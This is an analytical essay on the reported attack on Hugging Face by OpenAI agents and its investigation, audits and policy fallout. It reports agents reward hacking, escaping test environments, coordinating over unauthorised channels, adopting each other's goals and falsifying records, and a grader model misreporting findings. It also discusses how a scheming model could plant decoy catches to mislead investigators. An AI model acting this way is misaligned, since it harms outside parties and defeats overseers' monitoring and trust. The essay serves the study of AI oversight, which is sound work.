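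Even a few real examples can improve later detection. OpenAI reports that hindsight from the incident helped its monitoring software find more of the same kinds of behaviour.

### Four patterns in the Hugging Face case

To explain the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It identified four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

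Reward hacking had become more common during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied the code into its answer. It received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, although the site offered no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

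Persistence made the habit more dangerous. Agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason, and some had far more than OpenAI allows its customers. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break in the intended way. Impossible tasks also arose by accident in ordinary office work. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After trying for a long time, it tried unsuccessfully to get online by attacking the internal package store.

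OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training. It teaches models to share work through a collaboration tool, and in rare cases agents without the tool improvised their own channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level over one training run, which hid a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents.

Agents also took on goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI found that a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack sped up, more than 90% quickly joined in, by METR's count.

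OpenAI can try to correct these patterns in training, but it is less certain how far they explain the attack. Rewards for cheating may have caused it, or the model's growing ability may have led to both the cheating and the attack. Retraining the model without the faulty rewards and repeating the test would give better evidence. Outsiders cannot yet check the explanation, because METR's inquiry did not cover training, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from METR's report.

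The easiest problem to fix was a gap in monitoring. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it was not running that software on these evaluations. A company can close such a gap without knowing why its agents misbehaved.

### The outside inquiry

METR and Redwood Research agreed the scope of their inquiry with OpenAI on 29 July. The inquiry had seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say whether the removals mattered. METR says that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed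 nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The three researchers could not question the model that led the attack, and OpenAI told them its own staff could not either. This ruled out testing the model's motive by changing the incentive. The team worked from records and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. When the team arrived at the end of July, it had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It later received about 200 more, and late on the final day it received the full contents of the message board, about 1.2 million entries. The team wrote in its draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

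OpenAI invited the researchers back on 5 and 6 August. They decoded files from the board and learned more about how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation had been. They also worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30%. It had found those transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method that tends to miss activity nobody yet knows to look for.

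For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They could now piece together the agents' large joint projects for the first time. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

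If the inquiry had ended after two days, the published account would have missed much of this. But the $400,000 of computing credits comes to about $300 per transcript, and at that rate, reading a million transcripts would cost $300 million. Even then, the AI agents that did most of the reading made errors that the researchers were slow to notice, and their analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. A company can afford this for one incident, but it needs a much cheaper method to search everything else.

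### The search for earlier incidents

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a retrospective review, which is a wider search of old records for earlier incidents once one has been discovered. Of the cases with public figures, this review probably yielded the most from a single discovery.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records, uses roughly 7,000 advanced Nvidia chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence. The cost works out to about $3 per chip per hour, so it may not include the investigators' pay.

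By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends notifications even when it can't establish whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notification doesn't confirm a breach. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) describes the notifications as a way to let organisations take security measures, whether or not an agent stole anything.

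In Australia, OpenAI has notified the operators of six government websites since September. In June, an agent bypassed restrictions on the Medicare statistics portal while researching spending on medicines, but the authorities did not hear of it until September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) relays a Guardian report of another unauthorised access in June, to unpublished New South Wales government data on past bushfires. OpenAI discovered it on 29 September and told the state after a 48-hour review. Several of the other Australian cases involved only public information, according to TechSpot.

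Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI added four cases to its public list in October, bringing the total to 19. All four happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It classed two as critical. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. In the other, a model looking up public data went on to access and change internal systems. In a less severe case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and spent money from it to complete a task.

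As with Hugging Face, none of these cases is confirmed sabotage, so the review shows only what a company can gain by following up an unauthorised act. A search for sabotage might find much less, because the agents in these incidents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and a scheming model would have reason to hide it.

A catch also makes each later audit more productive. In the earlier example, sabotage made up one action in 10,000, and one flag in 21 was real. If a first catch leads the company to raise its estimate to one action in 1,000, and the new estimate is right, about one flag in three will be real, even if the auditors are no better at their work.

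The price of OpenAI's results is harder to judge. If OpenAI had spent $500,000 a day for the 68 days from 21 July to 26 September, the total would be $34 million, or about $340,000 for each of 100 organisations. The actual cost may be lower, since a search of this size takes time to build up. The benefit of a notice also varies widely. It could prevent a serious theft if it leads an organisation to replace a stolen password, but it may be worth almost nothing if it concerns public data.

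Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's list happened in May or June, and good audits at the time might have found some of them before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could have done part of its current search earlier, when a discovery would have prevented more harm.

A review can also help a company estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered. Suppose routine audits found eight incidents in one period, and a later review of the same period found 20, including four of those eight. Since the review found half of the incidents the audits had found, it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 40. The two searches together found 24, leaving about 16 undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The estimate will be too low if incidents that escape one search also tend to escape the other.

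### How much further catches add

More than two months after the Hugging Face attack, it was still the most severe case OpenAI had found, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Severe incidents are easier to notice, so a company is likely to find its worst ones early. Later finds will often add less, although investigators can still learn from a mild incident if it is of a new kind.

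Shlegeris guesses that a company would need 10 to 1,000 catches, and each catch is worth much less at the top of that range than at the bottom. Suppose a company tests a new detection method on caught attempts that it had set aside for testing. If the method recognises every one of 10 attempts, the company can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 26% of attempts like them. With 100 attempts the limit falls to about 3%, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.3%.

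Going from 10 catches to 100 therefore lowers the limit by 23 percentage points, and the next 900 lower it by less than three. Those 900 may still be worth having if a single missed attempt could be catastrophic, because they cut the largest plausible miss rate tenfold. For most other purposes, the company would have learned nearly all it needed from the first 100.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they read the same message board and copied one another's methods. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between cases. The 700 agents count as about 10 independent cases if r is 0.1, and about two if r is 0.5. A company could have hundreds of transcripts from one attack and still be at the bottom of Shlegeris's range.

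METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, including 25 with elements of both overreach and deception. That number is within the range, but the catalogue covers many kinds of unauthorised acts by different models. Shlegeris's guess is about repeated attempts by a model that a company has already caught scheming, and nobody has published a confirmed example of that.

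The variety of catches matters as well as their number. Suppose a model's sabotage attempts come in four kinds, which make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of attempts. After one catch, the next has a 64% chance of being a new kind. After 10 catches the chance is about 7%, and after 50 it is about 0.4%.

A real company would not know how many kinds there were. It could estimate the chance that the next catch will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of catches, a rule I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. If four of 20 catches are the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 20%, and the company still has much to learn. If every kind has turned up several times, more catches of the same model will probably teach it little.

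### Why the lessons may not hold

A company may get better at recognising the cases it has found without getting better at finding others. OpenAI used hindsight from the Hugging Face incident to improve its monitoring software, and reports that the software is very effective at flagging activity from that incident. This is little evidence of how well the software would flag other failures, because OpenAI used the same incident to improve it. As Chen and colleagues found with retraining, a fix developed against a single test may not carry over to new situations.

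OpenAI could try a harder test by setting aside one kind of incident, improving the software using the rest, and then checking whether it detects the kind that was left out. Investigators who search past records for familiar behaviour will find more of it, and without such a test they may mistake the additional cases for better understanding. Reading some records at random, including ones the software classified as harmless, would give the company a chance to find unfamiliar behaviour.

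A scheming model might also use a decoy, making one kind of attempt in order to be caught so that investigators concentrate on that kind and neglect another. This would make little sense if the company withdrew the model after the first catch, because the model would lose its own chance to act. It makes more sense if the company keeps using the model, which is also when the company would be collecting the dozens or hundreds of catches that Shlegeris hopes for. Decoys are therefore more likely when the company is relying on this data, and they would make the data less trustworthy. The Hugging Face records give no particular reason to suspect a decoy, because the agents aimed their deception mainly at an automated scorer.

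The lessons may also not apply to the next model. OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, and a model with different training might go wrong in other ways. There is some evidence that the problem was not limited to one model. On 19 July, agents using another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. But this happened in the same research environment, so it doesn't show how well the lessons apply elsewhere.

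OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. On 6 October, according to Forlini, a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. This model was supposed to be judging a test, whereas the agents in July had been trying to pass tests. A company that relies on AI systems to search its records has to allow for the possibility that they will also misreport what they find.

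## Using a catch as political evidence

A company can repair its own model after a catch, but it cannot make its competitors more careful. Governments can require more care from every company, and an incident may give them a reason to do so. People who work on AI policy call an incident a warning shot if it reveals a larger danger and might prompt action against that danger. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented candidate for a warning shot so far, although the agents were after a test score and nobody has shown that they were trying to sabotage OpenAI.

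### How an incident becomes a reason for policy

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments tend to act when officials recognise a problem while specialists have a remedy ready and the political mood allows action. Advocates may wait years for a problem to attach their remedy to. Kingdon thought that an accident rarely changes policy unless it confirms a worry officials already had or follows other accidents of the same kind.

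Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". He defined these as events that are sudden and uncommon, do harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a good example. Congress had already argued over oil spill bills for more than a decade, and the Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the spill.

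A catch inside a company usually doesn't meet the last part of Birkland's definition. An oil company can't hide a large spill for long, so it has little time to influence how the public understands it. A developer that catches its own model attempting sabotage may know for months before anyone else does, and it decides how much to disclose.

For a catch to influence policy, people without technical training have to understand what happened, and outsiders have to be able to verify it. Investigators also have to trace it to a cause that a rule could address, and someone has to have a suitable rule ready. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 24%. If secrecy halved the chance of outside verification to 35%, the chance of all four holding would also halve, to 12%.

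*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, compares the Hugging Face attack with earlier incidents that had much less effect. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several intrusions. The news made front pages, but the largest response in Washington was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages. Few people noticed, because the account was deep inside a 244-page document. An attacker using Claude and ChatGPT broke into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, but this too attracted little attention.

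The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack drew a political response because it made a good story and because a leading AI company said it mattered. Both probably helped, but the cases also differ. People directed the Mexican and Chinese attacks, so it was natural to blame them. The essay also concedes that OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which made their attack more serious than Anthropic's incidents. The Mexican case is still a useful warning against assuming that a large enough harm will produce a response.

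An incident that alarms people may not make them want AI restrained. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists a desire for restraint among eight conditions for an effective warning shot, and argues that a cyberattack could easily increase demand for AI in defence. This partly happened after the attack on Hugging Face. The company had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models kept refusing its requests, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that defenders needed models without such restrictions. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes as mostly a lobbying effort. Others could cite the same attack to argue for tighter control of AI.

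Using a catch as political evidence has a further problem if the main concern is an AI far more capable than today's. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, so people might adopt measures that work only against such systems.

### Whether a foiled attempt persuades less than a completed one

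A catch is worth less if stopping the attempt also removes evidence that might have persuaded a government to act. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Jan Kulveit makes this argument about AI control, the field that designs safeguards meant to work even on a misaligned AI. He thinks society already has many ways of resisting a takeover, so if a company's safeguards didn't stop a misaligned AI, something else usually would, and the public would see a moderately serious incident. He expects the safeguards to make incidents of that size rarer, leaving mostly minor ones that people ignore and catastrophes that come too late to learn from.

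Kulveit also doubts that companies would be candid about the attempts they stop. A detailed account could threaten a company's survival, so he expects bland statements that its safety systems had "performed as designed". He points to aviation, where regulators often acted only after people had died, even when specialists already understood the problem.

Greenblatt replied beneath the essay that the concern was real but that he doubted control did net harm. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of dangerous behaviour were to avoid looking for it. Kulveit would be right only if safeguards prevented many incidents that would otherwise cause a strong public response with little risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt's clearest example was a weak AI that escapes and does obvious damage with less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting power. He thought this unlikely, because an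 AI seriously seeking power would usually do better by sabotaging work inside the company, where the public would never see it and only the company could catch it.

The disagreement depends largely on how many missed attempts would become public. Suppose a catch leads to useful policy 10% of the time, and a completed attack does so 30% of the time if the public learns of it. If half of missed attacks become public, a missed attempt leads to useful policy 15% of the time, more often than a catch does. If a third become public, the rate is 10%, the same as for a catch. If fewer do, a catch is better political evidence, even ignoring the damage from missed attacks.

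The damage from a missed attack also matters. If useful policy is worth 1,000 units, the extra five percentage points in the first case are worth 50. A missed attack with a 1% chance of destroying 10,000 units has an expected loss of 100, so preventing it is still better.

Another commenter objected that it seems "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he wasn't proposing that anyone create warning shots. He compared control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods and so encourages people to build beside the river, where a larger flood will do more damage. The commenter replied that the houses already there still need protecting.

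The Hugging Face incident supports Kulveit's view of how much companies disclose voluntarily. OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board and their scanning weeks before the attack, but the public heard nothing until the agents had broken into another company. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June, the episode might have become a paragraph in a technical document, as the Mythos escape did. Instead, the attack harmed a third party before anyone understood it, and members of Congress introduced a bill two days after OpenAI said its models were responsible.

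But the case also supports Greenblatt's argument, because completed attacks often went unnoticed until someone searched for them. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it. Anthropic discovered three similar intrusions by its models only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. The Australian authorities heard of a June incident only when OpenAI told them in September. A scheming model would try harder to hide, so even fewer of its successes might become public.

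Kulveit's strongest point is about secrecy, which a company can address without letting more attempts succeed. It could promise to report every confirmed catch, with the supporting records, to outside investigators who are free to publish. A foiled attempt would probably still be less vivid than a completed one, but people would no longer have to rely on the company's account of it.

### The response in Washington

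The bill of 23 July was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which inspired it, because the attack began in a structured test and the model that led it was unreleased.

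Inquiries followed on 3 August, when the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. A week later, 29 House Democrats signed a letter to OpenAI and 22 signed one to Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They asked how OpenAI had monitored its agents and what Anthropic had changed since its own breaches, and they called for hearings.

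On 9 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee inquiry with 16 detailed questions and a deadline of 1 October. According to Reuters, he accused OpenAI of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, and complained that it had "redacted many important details" from its account. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter about reports that agents had used public websites to coordinate. These inquiries could uncover facts, but they didn't oblige the companies to change how they worked.

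The same day, OpenAI called for compulsory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). President Trump, by contrast, had said by 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

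On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it had agreed with China to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a wider dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't impose any duty on developers.

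On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the major AI developers. The investigation could have legal consequences, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

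Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI by early December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes bills and drafts circulating on 4 December, with no clear consensus about which ideas could become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that mentions data centres, but that bill concerns permits and electricity costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

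The calendar explains part of this. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in mid-September that the chance of action before the November elections had almost gone, and the House was in recess until November. Nineteen weeks without a statute is also not very long compared with the wait for the *Exxon Valdez* law. The elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

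### How much the incident caused

Some of the strongest government action came before the attack. In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test new models before release. Later that week, the government imposed export controls because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and another model, Mythos, for two weeks. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, attribute the policy change to the alarm Mythos had caused among security officials since April. The FTC inquiry also began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

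The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require audits and incident reports, grew out of a draft its sponsors published in June, before the attack. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI because of the Hugging Face attack. The bill's emergency powers would cover a developer's internal use of a model, so in that respect it fits the incident better than the Kill Switch Act. The bill's history is close to Kingdon's account, in which an event increases support for a remedy that already exists.

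Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were negotiating another bipartisan bill in September. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report from unnamed sources that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. The attack may have made his warning more believable, but his resignation apparently influenced these senators more than a technical report on 1,200 agents did. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, may not have been prompted by the attack either. It would require government reviews of powerful models before release, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* presents it as going beyond the voluntary approach of the June executive order.

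The attack held attention longer than the earlier incidents had because more discoveries followed it. By September, Anthropic and Meta had reported breaches by their own agents, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten public websites for unauthorised messages. Hawley opened his inquiry seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and cited "new, disturbing evidence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had already told Fortune in July that the attack might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed officials.

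The clearest lasting change in Congress so far may be the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed it. The caucus plans to draft bills, quickly assess the causes of AI incidents, and advise Congress on how to respond. Moran, who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, is one of its leaders. If the caucus works as planned, its members will already know what to ask when they learn of the next serious catch.

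A separate scandal produced binding rules much faster. In late October, the New York Times reported that American officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Within four weeks, the Commerce Department had tightened a rule on Chinese access to advanced chips and restricted exports to seven companies, including Megaspeed, the woman's former employer. The department could use powers it already had, and chip controls addressed a familiar worry about China. Officials had no such ready-made response to the Hugging Face case, apart from export controls designed for other purposes.

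Polls can't show how much the attack changed public opinion. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives a sample of 1,277. If the August sample was about as large, the three-point rise could easily be chance, and both polls came after the attack anyway.

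A September poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about 80% thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But on 23 June, less than three weeks before the attack, Rice (2026) reported in *Poll: Americans say 'too little' AI regulations* that many Americans already wanted more regulation. Other concerns also shape these answers. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and many may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs.

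The attack probably sped up inquiries and changed the content of some bills, but the demand for regulation and the government's use of its existing powers had begun earlier. A company estimating the political value of a catch should count only the difference the catch makes. If a catch raises the chance of a useful law from 20% to 25%, the company should credit it with five percentage points.

### Sceptical readings

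Some people dismissed the attack as hype. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick says she thinks OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement for powerful models, though she doesn't claim that the company staged the attack. She also notes that Hugging Face, the victim, joined OpenAI's programme for trusted security users. Platformer's columnist replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days, and ended up with law enforcement involved. This is a strong answer to the claim of a publicity stunt but a weaker one to Klonick, because a company can describe a real failure in flattering terms.

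Klonick treats the attack as a security lapse. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and built a test environment that its agents could leave, and one security specialist called the result "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She argues that the story of an unstoppable machine leads politicians towards kill switches, when they should focus on incident reporting, independent audits of testing, security standards and liability for harm to others. A poor rule would also be hard to replace once adopted.

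She was writing in July, before METR reported that many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. That finding makes it hard to treat the lapse as the whole explanation. But her remedies don't depend on why the agents acted as they did, which is an advantage when the evidence falls short of confirmed sabotage. They would help against a careless developer or a scheming model, and politicians who disagree about the danger of AI could support them for different reasons.

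A confirmed catch of sabotage would answer some of the sceptics, since investigators would have shown that the act was deliberate and meant to cause harm. But it might be harder to use politically than the Hugging Face case. There might be no outside victim, and the proof might consist of hundreds of repeated trials on a company's own machines. Two companies had matching records in the Hugging Face case. If only one company had records, much more would depend on an independent investigator, and redactions like those that angered Hawley would do more damage. If a company announced sabotage and later had to withdraw the claim, the next catch would also be less convincing, which is another reason for the high standard of proof that Redwood Research recommends.

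The public may also grow used to such incidents. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that if cyberattacks increase gradually, there could be no single moment at which people demand change. The Chinese hacking campaign of 2025 had largely dropped out of the news within two months. The Hugging Face incident has held attention longer. Lieu was still pressing for his bill in November, and the autumn polls show no sign that people have stopped worrying. But an incident no worse than this one may get less of a response once the public has heard about dozens.

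## Why a company may gain less from a catch than the public does

A company that audits its AI pays for every audit, but much of the benefit of a catch goes to others. Rival developers can learn from the failure without paying to find it, and governments can use the evidence to write better rules. The company gains a safer model and a lower risk of a disaster it would be liable for. But it may also lose revenue, damage its reputation and hand evidence to people who want to sue it.

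When an activity benefits people who don't pay for it, economists call that benefit a positive externality, and companies usually do too little of the activity. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show how this could work when a company confirms and publishes a catch.

| Effect of the catch | Company | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stopped on the spot | 5 | 15 |
| Safer later models and less future liability | 20 | 40 |
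| Lessons for other developers | 0 | 40 |
| Evidence for policy | 0 | 30 |
| Investigation and repair | −10 | 0 |
| Disruption from a pause | −12 | −5 |
| Reputation and legal costs | −25 | 0 |
| Total | −22 | 120 |

Everyone else gains $120 million and the company loses $22 million. If the company keeps the catch secret, it avoids the last $25 million of costs and comes out $3 million ahead, but everyone else loses $70 million worth of lessons and evidence.

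On the same figures, a company might not look for sabotage in the first place. Suppose an audit programme costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of producing this catch. If the company publishes, the programme brings society as a whole an expected $19.6 million (20% of $98 million), so it is well worth buying. Excluding the programme's cost, the company expects to gain only $0.6 million if it can stay silent and to lose $4.4 million if it has to publish. It won't buy the programme in either case, and a duty to publish makes the programme even less attractive.

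However, the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 require its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' money, in safety and security decisions, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains. A committee of OpenAI's parent nonprofit can also halt a release, and its chair has testified that the committee formally requested two delays. But the chair is the only member of the nonprofit's board who doesn't also sit on the company's. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and it doesn't know whether the committee heard about the earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face.

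### What the incident cost OpenAI

By 5 August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of chip time to investigate the attack. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three specialists in AI infrastructure what this would cost. They estimated between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and she considered about $7 million a safe estimate. OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget, in which case the main loss was delayed research. The wider search of old records later added more than $500,000 a day.

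Investors' reactions could matter far more. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects the company's handling of the incident to affect the opening price. The nonprofit's stake alone is worth close to $200 billion, so a 0.1% fall would cost it about $200 million, more than 13 times the highest estimate for the chip time. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to reassure investors, which it might do by being open or by saying very little.

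In a letter dated 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told the company to preserve its records of the attack, of any earlier intrusion by its models, and of any concerns about safeguards. They also told it to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. They argued that OpenAI had been "on notice", partly because an agent had reportedly left notes on how to escape its restrictions. Outsiders can therefore use a record of an early warning as evidence that a company knew about a danger.

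In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers directing investigations of data breaches often discourage written reports and recommendations, because an opponent might obtain them in court. A developer that handled a catch this way would have fewer written findings to learn from or share.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it tested them. He brings one claim under the state's unfair competition law and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community. No court has ruled on these allegations.

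Bonta doesn't need to prove that the agents were attempting sabotage. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment.

California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the cost of one day of OpenAI's search through its records. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. If a court did that for a million people, the two defendants' penalties would total $5 billion. A company deciding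 whether to publish a catch can't easily plan for such a wide range of possible penalties.

The number of incidents is disputed. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly. OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents in October, but the two counts may not cover the same things. The larger count covers cases OpenAI reported to the state, and International Business Times UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the state says it can't tell because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

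OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

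Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that whatever they publish will appear in a lawsuit. They would misread the case if they also concluded that they are safer not looking. The state blames OpenAI for inadequate monitoring and accuses it of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, so under that argument a company could be liable for a warning it never saw.

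The suit may produce some of the public value that OpenAI's disclosures did not. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that evidence exchanged before trial could give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that. California also has a financial interest in the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

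### The wiki that OpenAI didn't mention

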